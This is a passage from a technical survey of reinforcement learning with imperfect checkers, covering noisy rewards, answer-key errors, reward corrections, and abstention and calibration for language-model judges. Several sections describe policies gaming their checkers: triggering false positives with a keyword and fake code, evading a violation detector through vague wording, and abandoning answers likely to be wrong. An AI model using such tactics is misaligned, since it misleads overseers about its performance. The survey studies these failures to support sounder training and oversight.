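At a J of 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives in Rad and colleagues' test, while the opposite was true in the GSM8K experiments. The difference may come from how often the policy was already right, because in the equation the speed of learning rises with $J/\tilde{\sigma}$. For a problem that the policy solves 12.8% of the time, with J still at 0.3, this ratio is 1.56 if the checker makes only false negatives and 0.68 if it makes only false positives. The ratios are equal for a problem solved half the time, and false negatives slow learning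 more on easier problems. GSM8K problems are fairly easy for the policy. Neither result supports a general rule about which error is worse.

### How much random error training tolerates

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, studied noisy rewards by reversing the reward for every answer to a randomly chosen share of questions. Gupta and Joshi give the main results. With 40% of questions reversed, which makes J 0.2, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% when trained with correct rewards. At 50%, where J is zero, it failed to learn. However, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% of questions reversed, although J was still 0.4 and the theory predicts slower learning at worst.

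Qwen models may tolerate bad rewards unusually well on MATH-500. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on this benchmark from random rewards and 29.1 points from correct ones, while Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is that the model saw the benchmark in its training data. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) finds more generally that tolerance of bad rewards depends on how well the base model already fits the task. A model that already fits the task well may need less information from the rewards, so errors in them would do less harm.

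The harm from errors also depends on whether they affect whole groups or single answers. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, and scored each answer by the share of unit tests it passed. Reversing the results for a whole group changes the sign of every advantage in it. If this happens with probability $q$, the expected advantage is $1 - 2q$ times the true one. With 20% of groups reversed, the average validation reward stayed within 1 point of the clean run's 89.0, and with 30% reversed it was 2 points lower. The confidence intervals allow somewhat larger losses.

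Reversing the verdicts on single answers did more damage than reversing them for whole groups. At a rate of 10%, the best validation reward fell from 90.0 to 86.4 with single-answer reversals and to 89.1 with whole-group reversals. The single-answer figure comes from just two runs. GRPO's normalisation is a likely reason for the difference. Suppose all eight answers to a question are wrong and rewards are 0 or 1. Reversing all eight verdicts leaves the rewards equal, so the policy learns nothing from the group. If only one verdict is reversed, that wrong answer gets an advantage of +2.65, and the update pushes the policy towards it. These pushes cancel over many updates, but they make training noisier.

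### Wrong answer keys that match the policy's mistakes

A checker that compares answers perfectly can still give wrong verdicts if the answer key is wrong. Earlier studies reported that policies learned almost as well from "100% incorrect" keys as from correct ones. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) rechecked one of these datasets, whose wrong keys were mistakes made by Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They removed the 16.4% of entries that failed their checks, mostly because the supposedly wrong answer was right, and trained the same model on the remaining 12,769 problems.

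In Zhu and Kang's experiments, a model trained on wrong answer keys scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than the same model trained on correct keys. It scored about the same when they rewarded any answer in the right format, so the wrong keys added nothing useful. When they mixed correct and wrong keys, the average drop in accuracy across five benchmarks grew from 1.5 points with 10% wrong keys to 9.8 points with 100%.

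Calculating J for a single question shows how this happens. If the key is wrong, the checker rejects every right answer, so the false-negative rate is 100%. If 40% of the policy's wrong answers match the key, the false-positive rate is 40% and J is 1 − 0.4 − 1, or −0.4. Training then reinforces that wrong answer. If the policy never produces the answer in the key, every reward is zero and the question should have no effect. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) calls the first kind of wrong label "active" and the second "inactive". A dataset can have a positive J overall even if J is negative on many of its questions.

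The training reward doesn't show the problem. In Zhu and Kang's runs, it was 149% higher with wrong answer keys than with correct ones, because the policy already tended to give the answers in the wrong keys. One result doesn't fit this explanation. Using random numbers as keys should have had little effect, but it lowered the model's accuracy well below its level before training.

The two papers report similar losses, although Zhu and Kang present their findings as a refutation of claims such as those of Lv and colleagues. Zhu and Kang's policy lost a little over 3 points on MATH-500 with half the keys wrong, and Lv and colleagues' policy lost 3.8 points with 40% of questions reversed. The comparison is rough because the models and setups differ. Much of the dispute is about whether training counts as robust when it produces a loss of that size.

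Human mistakes in real datasets can do more harm. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and corrected the 62% that contained errors. Five models were 5% to 12% less accurate when trained on the original version than when trained on the corrected one.

### Errors the policy can learn to produce

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. Errors are *random* if all right answers have the same chance of being marked wrong, and all wrong answers have the same chance of being marked right. They are *systematic* if the chance depends on something else in the question or answer, such as a format or a keyword. Random error rates stay constant during training, but systematic error rates can change because the policy can learn to produce outputs that trigger false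 positives or avoid false negatives.

Egashira and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract decimal numbers. They started with a perfect checker and added one kind of error at a time, with three main outcomes:

- **Delay.** Moderate random errors slowed learning but had little effect on final accuracy. So did a systematic false negative in which the checker rejected right answers in a common format. The policy stopped using the format and then learned normally.
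- **Plateau.** When the checker also accepted answers that were nearly right, accuracy rose and then stalled below the level of clean training. By about step 50, the false-positive rate was close to 100%, so almost every answer earned the full reward and the policy had no reason to improve.
- **Collapse.** When the checker accepted any output containing the word "python", the policy learned to write imitation code followed by an invented result. Its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for clean training.

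The keyword "Certainly" led only to a plateau, at 64.3%. The policy could open with that word and still solve the problem correctly, whereas "python" came with a bad method of solving it. According to Gupta and Joshi, the damage depended on how much the trigger improved an answer's advantage and how often the policy used it at the start. A trigger that worked only half the time didn't bring enough benefit for the policy to learn it.

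J measured at the start of training can therefore be misleading. A trigger that makes the checker accept any output barely affects the error rates when it appears in 1% of outputs, but once the policy uses it in every output, the checker accepts everything and J is zero. A lower starting error rate doesn't guarantee a better result either. In one comparison, training collapsed with a checker that accepted near misses unevenly around the true answer, but only plateaued with a symmetric version that made more errors.

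Real overseers can produce the same outcomes. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment with a language-model judge in which 5 of 10 training runs on maths problems collapsed after the policy found outputs that the judge wrongly accepted.

Many false positives are less dangerous. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied the incomplete unit tests that come with MBPP. The tests inflated the training reward by about 8 points but made almost no difference to accuracy on new problems, and false positives didn't become more common over 800 steps. However, nearly half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, a weakness not visible in the averages. These programs were concentrated in tasks that a developer could have identified in advance.

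### Groups with identical verdicts

Groups in which every advantage is zero, because all the answers got the same verdict, are common when there are only two possible rewards. For a policy that gets a question right with probability $p$, Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, give the probability that all $G$ answers receive the same correct verdict:

$$D = p^G + (1-p)^G$$

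With four answers, the chance that all the verdicts are the same is 12.5% for a question the policy gets right half the time and 66% for one it gets right 10% of the time. Using the average success rate $p$ for the whole dataset underestimates this chance, because policies tend to get some questions right almost every time and others almost never. When Nie and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K with groups of four, 69% of the 800 groups they logged had identical verdicts, mostly because every answer was wrong.

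False negatives add to the losses. If a policy is right half the time and the checker rejects 40% of its right answers, only 30% of answers earn a reward. The chance of identical verdicts in a group of four then doubles to 25%. *TinyV* (2025) found that rule-based maths checkers often make this error, mainly because of differences in language, format and notation. Gupta and Joshi report that correcting these verdicts raised post-training accuracy from 51.8% to 54.5%.

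The policy may still change when every advantage is zero, because a KL penalty keeps pulling it towards the reference model (*Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, 2026). The loss of signal is easy to miss because loss and accuracy curves can look stable (*Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, 2026).

Developers can avoid the problem without giving up yes-or-no verdicts. Nie and colleagues replaced GRPO's comparison with the group average by a fixed rule that gives accepted answers an advantage of +1 and rejected ones −1. After 200 steps, the fixed rule reached 73.8% on GSM8K, compared with 28.4% for GRPO and 25.5% for the untrained model. Groups of eight answers closed most of the gap, with 85.8% for the fixed rule and 81.7% for GRPO. Larger groups need more compute, but the fixed rule makes some checker mistakes more harmful. If the checker wrongly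 rejects every answer in a group, GRPO ignores the group, while the fixed rule trains the policy away from those correct answers.

### The case for hard verdicts, and correcting for known errors

Hard verdicts need only a cutoff, not a calibrated score, and they tolerate a good deal of random error. They may also leave less to exploit. According to Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers*, many developers convert rewards to 0 or 1 specifically to make checkers harder to game. An answer well below the cutoff gains nothing from small changes that please the checker, whereas a graded reward would pay for each one. (Hard verdicts aren't always the best use of a weak checker: Gupta and Joshi cite one that hurt training as a hard filter but helped as a source of soft vote weights.)

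Another advantage is that a developer who knows the error rates can correct for them. The formula for the expected reward can be turned around to give a corrected reward, which Cai and colleagues call the *backward* correction:

$$\hat{r} = \frac{\tilde{r} - \rho^+}{J}$$

If the checker accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, an accepted answer now gets a reward of (1 − 0.2) / 0.7, or about 1.14, and a rejected one gets about −0.29. The average reward is therefore 0.9 × 1.14 − 0.1 × 0.29 = 1 for a right answer and 0.2 × 1.14 − 0.8 × 0.29 = 0 for a wrong one, the same as with a perfect checker.

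Standard GRPO cancels this correction, because its normalisation removes any shift or rescaling of the rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore either divide by an estimate of what the standard deviation would have been without errors, or use Dr. GRPO, a variant without the division. With a single pair of error rates for the whole dataset, the correction then only multiplies every advantage by 1/J. Egashira and colleagues describe Cai and colleagues' correction similarly, as effectively a change in learning rate. This rescaling can still matter when there is a KL penalty, because it restores the balance between the reward and the penalty.

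El Mansouri and colleagues tested the method with Dr. GRPO and three reward models, whose scores they converted to yes-or-no verdicts. The first four rows of the table are for GSM8K and the last two are for APPS, a set of coding problems.

| Reward model | False positives | False negatives | J | Policy | Accuracy without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B-RM | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 | Qwen3-0.6B | 70.9% | 73.2% |
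| AceMath-7B-RM | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 | Llama-3.2-1B | 52.5% | 59.2% |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 21.6% | 32.4% | 0.46 | Qwen3-0.6B | 72.6% | 74.9% |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 21.6% | 32.4% | 0.46 | Llama-3.2-1B | 64.0% | 68.5% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 53.0% | 23.3% | 0.24 | Qwen3-0.6B | 9.0% | 10.5% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 53.0% | 23.3% | 0.24 | Llama-3.2-1B | 8.6% | 8.7% |

The correction helped in every case, but on GSM8K, training with the reward model that had the higher J produced worse policies. If the reward models' errors depended only on whether an answer was right, the higher J should have led to better policies. The way El Mansouri and colleagues measured the error rates may explain this. They set aside 20% of the training problems and made wrong answers by changing numbers in right ones, and a reward model may catch such errors more or less often than a policy's real mistakes.

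Correcting the rewards recovers only part of the lost accuracy, even when the error rates are known exactly. When El Mansouri and colleagues added random errors with a J of 0.1, the correction raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy on GSM8K from 48.4% to 56.3%, compared with 74.3% for training without the added errors. The corrected rewards are right on average, but some individual verdicts are still wrong, and dividing by a small J magnifies those mistakes. A low J is also harder to estimate, because the number of labelled examples needed for a given relative accuracy grows as $1/J^2$.

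Cai and colleagues also propose a *forward* correction, which needs only the false-negative rate and which they found more stable under heavy noise. A small language model rechecks about 10% of the answers that a rule-based checker rejects, which keeps the estimate of that rate current during training. Gupta and Joshi report that this raised accuracy from 20.4% to 31.2% when false negatives were tied to format. With real checkers, Cai and colleagues' corrections gained 1.2 to 2.8 points.

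These corrections fail when errors depend on the question. Zhu and Kang gave the forward correction the true error rates for a dataset in which half the answer keys were wrong, and it did no better than ordinary GRPO. A correction that uses one rate for the whole dataset treats every accepted answer alike, so it can't reverse the updates on questions where J is negative. Neither correction can restore a signal to groups with identical verdicts, because the rewards within each group remain equal. According to Gupta and Joshi, nobody has tested either correction against false positives that the policy can learn to trigger, where an error rate measured before training soon goes out of date.

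## Abstention: giving no verdict on uncertain cases

An overseer that *abstains* gives no verdict on the cases it is most likely to get wrong. Correcting for known error rates, by contrast, changes how much verdicts count but still gives every case one. *Ask for More Than Bayes Optimal* (Ndaoud, Radchenko and Rava, 2024) traces abstention to 1957, when Chow studied it as a way to make character-recognition systems more accurate.

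### Chow's rule

Under Chow's rule, the overseer chooses the option with the lowest expected loss. Let $p$ be the probability that an output is a violation, $c_m$ the loss from a miss, $c_f$ the loss from a false alarm and $d$ the loss from abstaining.

- Passing the output costs $p\,c_m$ on average.
- Flagging it costs $(1-p)\,c_f$ on average.
- Abstaining costs $d$, whatever $p$ is.

Passing is cheaper than abstaining if $p$ is below $d/c_m$, and flagging is cheaper if $p$ is above $1 - d/c_f$. The overseer should therefore abstain when

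$$\frac{d}{c_m} < p < 1 - \frac{d}{c_f}$$

Suppose a miss carries a loss of 10, a false alarm 1 and an abstention 0.5. The overseer should then abstain when the probability of a violation is between 0.05 and 0.5. At a probability of 0.2, the expected loss is 2 for passing the output, 0.8 for flagging it and 0.5 for abstaining. The abstention range is low because a 10% chance of a miss is as bad as a certain false alarm. If both errors carried a loss of 1 and abstaining carried a loss of 0.2, the range would be 0.2 to 0.8.

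Without the option to abstain, the best cutoff in the first example would be 1/11, or about 0.09. Passing and flagging both have an expected cost of 0.91 at that cutoff, and at any other score the better of the two has a lower expected cost. The overseer should therefore never abstain if the cost of abstaining is above 0.91. In general, the abstention band disappears when $d$ reaches $c_m c_f/(c_m + c_f)$. A developer whose reviewers are slow or expensive may do best to pass or flag every case, even if many scores are uncertain.

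The rule needs calibrated probabilities, which many judges and safety classifiers don't provide. It also needs costs, and Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, doubt that people can always supply them. For example, it is hard to put a number on the cost of an autopilot handing control back to the driver. They start instead from the error rate a user is willing to accept.

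### Coverage and selective risk

Geifman and El-Yaniv use two measures from earlier work by El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010). Let $g(x)$ be 1 if the overseer gives a verdict on case $x$ and 0 if it abstains, and let $\ell(x)$ be 1 if its verdict is wrong and 0 if it is right. *Coverage* is the share of cases that get a verdict, and *selective risk* is the error rate among those cases:

$$\text{coverage} = E[g(x)], \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{E[\ell(x)\,g(x)]}{E[g(x)]}$$

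If a judge gives verdicts on 300 of 400 cases and gets 15 of them wrong, its coverage is 75% and its selective risk is 5%. Lowering the confidence needed for a verdict raises coverage and usually raises the risk too. The *risk–coverage curve* plots risk against coverage for every possible cutoff. It depends only on how the judge ranks cases by confidence, so a badly overconfident judge can still have a good curve.

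Comparing two systems that can abstain requires both the share of questions each one answers and its accuracy on those questions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, give the example of a model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy and another that answers 80% with 90% accuracy. The second gives more right answers but also more wrong ones. These figures don't show which model is better at identifying when to abstain, because the second might also reach 99% on the 5% of questions it is most confident about. Any single score also assigns a value to abstaining. Overall accuracy counts an abstention as a wrong answer, while the rate of wrong answers counts it as a right one.

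Abstaining can bring the error rate below what any classifier could achieve on all cases, but it may mean giving no verdict on a large share of them. Ndaoud and colleagues illustrate this with two equally common classes whose scores follow normal distributions with means of 0 and 2 and a standard deviation of 1. The best possible classifier is wrong 15.9% of the time. Reducing the error rate to 5% on the cases that still get a verdict requires abstaining on about 43% of all cases, those nearest the midpoint between the means. This share falls quickly as the classes move apart.

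Developers can fix the selective risk and maximise coverage, or fix the coverage and minimise selective risk (*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, 2024). Fixing the coverage suits a team that can review only a certain number of cases a day. Most work on language-model judges fixes the risk instead.

### Setting a cutoff on labelled cases

A developer who wants an error rate below 10% could test the judge on labelled cases and choose the lowest cutoff that meets the target. But that cutoff may have met it by luck. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, use a procedure that allows for this:

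1. Choose a target error rate $\alpha$ and an acceptable probability $\delta$ of missing it, such as 10% for each.
2. Run the judge on a set of labelled cases that played no part in its training, and record its verdict and confidence on each.
3. For a given cutoff, count the $n$ verdicts at or above it and the $k$ errors among them.
4. Compute an upper bound on the true error rate. This is the highest rate at which $k$ or fewer errors in $n$ verdicts would still have a probability of at least $\delta$.
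5. Start with the strictest cutoff and lower it step by step. Keep the last cutoff before the bound first exceeds $\alpha$.

Suppose a developer has 400 labelled cases and gets these counts:

| Confidence needed | Verdicts | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 3 | 3.0% | 6.6% |
| 0.90 | 200 | 12 | 6.0% | 8.8% |
| 0.85 | 260 | 21 | 8.1% | 10.7% |

The developer should choose 0.90, which gives 50% coverage. At 0.85 the observed error rate is still below 10%, but the bound isn't. If new cases come from the same source as the labelled ones, the procedure picks a cutoff that meets the target at least 90% of the time.

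Strict limits on the error rate take many labelled cases to verify. Even if the judge makes no errors on the labelled cases, it takes 59 verdicts to show with 95% confidence that its error rate is at most 5%, and 299 to show that it is at most 1%.

Trying many cutoffs gives more chances for one to pass by luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv allow for this by dividing $\delta$ among the cutoffs they try, which makes each test stricter. Jung and colleagues can use the full $\delta$ each time because they test the cutoffs in a fixed order and stop at the first failure. Geifman and El-Yaniv tested their version on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using a network with a 6.5% error rate. With a target error rate of 1% and a confidence of 99.9%, the network gave verdicts on 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong.

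### Guarantees for language-model judges

Jung and colleagues applied the procedure to judges that pick the better of two texts. An error is a disagreement with the human label, or with the majority label where several people rated the pair. They chained three judges, from cheapest to most expensive, and abstained only if none was confident enough. The table compares this with simpler uses of GPT-4 over 1,000 random splits of the data. The target was 90% agreement for summaries of Reddit posts and 85% for conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots.

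| Method | Summaries: coverage | Summaries: runs that met the target | Chatbot Arena: coverage | Chatbot Arena: runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no abstention | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4, cutoff equal to the target | 89.6% | 42.0% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4, cutoff from observed errors | 57.7% | 47.5% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Three judges, cutoffs from the upper bound | 55.7% | 90.8% | 63.2% | 91.0% |

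Treating the judge's confidence as accurate almost never met the target on Chatbot Arena, and using the observed error rate met it about half the time. Using the upper bound met the target reliably with little or no loss of coverage, although this may be partly due to the extra judges. Coverage was still only 56% to 63%, but it rose to 79% on Chatbot Arena with a looser target of 80%.

On Chatbot Arena, the judges tended to abstain where human opinion was more divided. People agreed with the majority choice 81.5% of the time in cases without a verdict and 90.2% of the time when the judges gave one. But the guarantee covers only agreement with human labels. If raters had to pick one of two reasonable answers, the labels don't show that both were reasonable, and a judge can meet its target while sharing the raters' arbitrary tendencies.

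Factual questions are harder for a judge without an answer key. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) let the judge search the web when it wasn't confident and abstain if it was still unsure. They measured the share of answers that got a verdict when the error rate among verdicts had to stay below 20%. The figures below are for Qwen3-8B judging its own answers to four sets of questions. The last column uses a stricter calculation, explained below.

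| Questions | Coverage without search | Coverage with search | With search, strict calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 59% | 100% | 93% |
| PopQA | 3% | 100% | 100% |
| Natural Questions | 7% | 82% | 5% |
| HotpotQA | 5% | 74% | 30% |

Search made a large difference. Without it, the judge was right on only 44% to 71% of answers. Some of the gain may come from the second prompt rather than the search results, because coverage on HotpotQA still reached 57% when Badshah and colleagues left the space for those results empty.

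At a target of 5%, this judge's coverage with search was 12% on TriviaQA and zero on the other three sets. A guarantee doesn't make a weak judge useful, because the judge can meet a strict target only by abstaining on most or all cases.

The strict calculation is necessary because the method has two cutoffs, one for each stage, and Badshah and colleagues search many pairs for the one with the highest coverage. The upper bound is valid for any pair chosen in advance, but not necessarily for a pair chosen by this search. Correcting for the search restores the guarantee but cuts coverage on Natural Questions from 82% to 5%. The correction is probably much too strict, because neighbouring pairs accept nearly the same cases, and observed error rates stayed within the target without it. Still, the high coverage figures are supported by good test results, not a full proof.

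### When new cases differ from old ones

All these guarantees assume that new cases resemble the labelled ones, though moderate changes may do little harm. When Jung and colleagues set the cutoffs on texts from some chatbots and tested them on texts from others, more than 90% of runs still met the target, with slightly lower coverage. Badshah and colleagues repeated their web searches three months later and found that most of the top results had changed, but error rates stayed below the target.

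Training is a more serious problem because reinforcement learning changes the judged model with every update. Badshah and colleagues say that a change to the task, the judge or the judged model calls for new calibration. A cutoff set before training therefore has no formal guarantee after the first update. The developer can label fresh outputs at intervals and recalibrate, but the error rate between checks remains unknown.

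### A cutoff or a model trained to abstain

Developers can train a model to abstain instead of applying a cutoff to its confidence. Zhang and colleagues compared the two approaches on factual questions. TruthRL, one of the training methods they tested, gives a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Retraining with different rewards for abstaining barely changed the share of questions the model answered, so developers had little control over how often it answered.

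TruthRL produced fewer errors than a cutoff applied to the same starting model, but mainly because training improved its answers. It was no better at choosing which questions to decline. On average, 84.3% of the questions it declined were ones the starting model had got wrong, compared with 84.6% for a cutoff based on whether repeated answers had the same meaning. Zhang and colleagues then trained a model only for accuracy and added a cutoff afterwards. At equal coverage, this model's error rate was 1.5 points lower on average than TruthRL's, though it was lower in only 17 of 27 comparisons.

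These models answered questions rather than judging other models' outputs. If the result carries over to judges, developers may gain more from a better measure of confidence than from teaching a judge to say "cannot tell".

### Groups with confident errors

A low average error rate can hide a high one in part of the data. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tests abstention on five datasets where models learn misleading shortcuts. In one, a set of chest X-rays, a model can learn to look for a chest tube instead of fluid around the lungs, because doctors often treat the fluid with a tube. The model may then be confidently wrong about patients with fluid but no tube, who most need a diagnosis. Abstaining removes the least confident verdicts, so it leaves those errors in place.

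On all five datasets, average accuracy rose as the model abstained more, but accuracy for the worst-performing group rose less or fell. In a test of whether one sentence follows from another, halving the share of cases the model answered raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst, which widened the gap between them from 12 points to 20. On photographs sorted by hair colour, the worst group's accuracy fell as the model abstained more. On the toxicity labels in Civil Comments, it sometimes rose slightly and sometimes fell.

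Jones and colleagues compared the classifiers with a baseline that spread the same numbers of right and wrong verdicts across the groups at random. The classifiers did substantially worse on the worst group than the baseline did.

As a remedy, they first trained models to be about equally accurate for every group when giving a verdict on every case. Letting these models abstain then improved accuracy for all groups. This training requires group labels, which developers often lack. Ndaoud and colleagues mention two later methods, by Schreuder and Chzhen (2021) and Rava and colleagues (2024), that turn existing classifiers into fairer ones with an option to abstain. A developer who can identify the groups could also set a separate cutoff for each, but every group would then need its own labelled cases.

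### The value of a missing verdict in training

A training algorithm has to handle an unjudged case immediately, whereas outside training someone can review it later or a second judge can take it. When a violation detector abstains during training, the developer can give the output no penalty, give it the full penalty or remove it from the batch. Each choice affects what the policy learns about outputs that are hard to judge.

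When the detector abstains and no penalty is applied, a violation gets the same reward as a compliant output. A policy that gains something from a violation, such as a higher helpfulness score, can keep that gain by wording its output so that the detector abstains. Learning to do this may be easier than learning to comply. It can happen without a deliberate strategy, because training reinforces any vague or obscure wording that happens to avoid the penalty.

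In one experiment by Gupta and Joshi, half the training runs collapsed because a judge accepted bad outputs. They report that most of the collapsed policies ended up producing empty outputs. An overseer that abstains on empty outputs without penalizing them would have the same effect.

The full penalty removes this incentive and encourages clear outputs. But if 20% of the unjudged outputs are violations, 80% of the penalties fall on compliant ones. The policy may then avoid whole subjects where the detector is often uncertain, such as chemistry or medicine, even when its answers would be acceptable.

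Giving uncertain cases a middle score can still reward a policy for being unclear. Suppose a checker gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.5 when it can't tell. A policy that gets a question right 20% of the time scores 0.2 on average if the checker can assess its answer, and 0.5 if it can't. In general, the policy gains from being unclear whenever its chance of being right is below the score for a missing verdict. The incentive is therefore strongest on hard questions, where oversight matters most.

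### Cut-off answers: penalise or remove?

The best evidence on these choices comes from answers cut off at the token limit, which is the maximum number of tokens the developer lets the policy write. The checker finds no final result in such an answer and can't determine whether the reasoning was sound. The developer can treat the answer as wrong or *mask* it, which means leaving it out of the update.

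*DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, at first penalised answers cut off at the length limit, which punished sound reasoning for being long. When these answers were masked, so that they didn't affect training, Qwen2.5-32B's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 30 to 36. A graded penalty later helped raise it from 38 to 41. The penalty was zero up to 16,384 tokens, then grew steadily to 1 at the limit of 20,480, so a right answer of 18,432 tokens earned 0.5 instead of 1.

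Masking isn't always better than a negative reward. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) compared the two in four successive stages of mathematics training, each with a higher token limit. Masking clearly helped at 8,000 tokens and helped less at 16,000. The two were nearly equal at 24,000, and at 32,000 the negative reward worked better and also gave shorter answers. The paper's explanation is that a low limit cuts off many good solutions, so the penalties are mostly noise, and that far fewer are cut off as the limit rises. The model had also become stronger by the later stages, which may account for some of the change.

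Two other papers found that masking can encourage long answers. *Part I* (2025) compared common reinforcement-learning techniques and found that masking made answers shorter with a limit of 8,000 tokens but longer with a limit of 20,000. In *VL Norm* (2025), a small model trained on an arithmetic game wrote its longest answers with masking, probably because it was no longer penalized for going over the limit. The graded penalty produced the shortest answers, which left the model less room to explore. Neither masking nor the graded penalty improved results in that setting.

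Penalties also have side effects. *DLER* (2025), which trained models to reason more briefly, found that for many prompts all 16 answers scored zero, mostly because all exceeded the target length. The policy then learned mainly from shorter, easier problems that it could already solve. A full penalty could cause the same kind of avoidance in subjects where a detector is often unsure.

*What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes a compromise in which a training run replaced the advantage $A$ of each cut-off turn with $\min(A, 0) - 0.1$. An advantage of +0.5 became −0.1, and an advantage of −0.3 became −0.4. A cut-off turn could therefore never become more probable through its own reward, but one with a positive advantage received only a small penalty.

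The results suggest that the best treatment depends on whether the unjudged outputs are mostly good or mostly bad. Penalising them mainly adds errors if most are good, while ignoring them discards a useful signal if most are bad. A developer using a violation detector can find out which is true by labelling a random sample of the cases on which the detector abstains, and should repeat this during training because the mix can change.

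### How removal can reward evasion

Removing unjudged outputs changes the average against which the algorithm compares the remaining outputs, even though the policy learns nothing directly from the removed ones. Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *EasyPPO* with PPO, an older relative of GRPO. Instead of a group average, PPO uses a *critic*, a second network that learns to predict the reward.

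Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on 200 programming problems with a limit of 32,768 tokens. When they excluded cut-off answers from training for both the policy and the critic, the average reward of finished answers rose. But the share of cut-off answers approached 100%, so the overall reward stayed low.

Their analysis explains why. Let $C$ mean that the answer is finished, $R$ the reward and $V$ the critic's prediction for the prompt. If the policy $\pi$ learns only from finished answers, a rearranged form of their result gives the average update as

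$$E[(R - V)\,\nabla \log \pi \mid C] = \nabla E[R \mid C] + \big(E[R \mid C] - V\big)\,\nabla \log P(C)$$

The first term on the right raises the average reward of finished answers, and the second changes how often the policy finishes. A critic trained only on finished answers learns to predict $E[R \mid C]$, which makes the second term zero, so nothing directly encourages the policy to finish. The policy can then raise the average reward of its finished answers by failing to finish those that would have been wrong.

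For example, suppose a policy finishes 100 answers and gets 60 right, then later finishes only 20 and gets 18 right. The average reward of finished answers rises from 0.6 to 0.9, while the number of right answers falls from 60 to 18. A developer who tracks only judged outputs would see an improvement.

To fix this, Zhou and colleagues removed cut-off answers from the policy's training but kept them in the critic's. The critic then predicts the average reward over all answers. Since cut-off answers usually score lower, $V$ is below $E[R \mid C]$, so the second term becomes positive and the update favours finishing. Of the three treatments they compared, this one was the most stable and scored highest, although cut-off answers briefly became common again near step 160. When they removed no cut-off answers, the reward collapsed repeatedly.

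Developers using GRPO face a similar choice. They can drop unjudged outputs before computing the group average, or include them in the average with a default reward but exclude them from the update. By the same logic, the second option discourages unjudgeable outputs only if the default reward is lower than the average reward for judged outputs. Nobody appears to have tested this with a safety detector that abstains.

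### Claims that a checker can't settle

An answer can also be complete and clear but make claims for which there is no available evidence. There is little research on how to reward such claims, and most of it concerns formal logic or factual questions rather than safety.

A judge that can abstain must first distinguish missing evidence from contrary evidence. *LLMpedia* (2026), which has a language model write an encyclopedia and then checks its claims, uses the verdicts "supported", "refuted" and "insufficient". Under its instructions, the judge must never mark a claim as refuted just because the evidence doesn't mention it. Without that rule, the measured rate of false claims would be too high, and a reward based on the verdicts would punish a policy for true but obscure statements.

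Rewarding only supported claims can also encourage filler. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) examined a method whose reward depends on the number of supported claims and the total number of claims. A true but irrelevant claim counted as much as a relevant one, so the policy could raise its reward by adding irrelevant claims that were easy to check.

*VeriLogic* (2026) trains models on logic problems whose answer may be "true", "false" or "unknown". A proof checker can reward a proof that a statement is true or false, but it has nothing to check for "unknown", so that verdict can earn credit for being right and for matching the final answer, but none for proof. If a line of reasoning is unreadable, the method removes it from the update. An unreadable final answer earns no credit for correctness, so the model can't gain that credit by making its answer impossible to check.

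*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) gives the most direct analysis. It studies a policy that must either prove a statement or show that no proof exists. If the policy calls a statement provable but gives no valid proof, the checker can't tell whether the statement is provable and the attempt failed, or the statement has no proof and the policy is bluffing, so the reward must be the same in both cases. Training can eliminate valid demonstrations that no proof exists only if an unproved claim of "provable" gets more reward than an unsupported claim of "unprovable", and it can eliminate valid proofs only if the reverse is true. Both risks disappear if the two unsupported claims get the same reward and a valid demonstration of either kind gets more. Giving partial credit for a failed proof also rewards bluffing.

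## Deferral: passing uncertain cases to a second judge

Unlike abstention, deferral still gives uncertain cases a verdict, so a training algorithm doesn't need a default reward for unjudged outputs. But the second judge has to be better than the first on the deferred cases, and its overall accuracy doesn't show whether it is.

### When deferral pays

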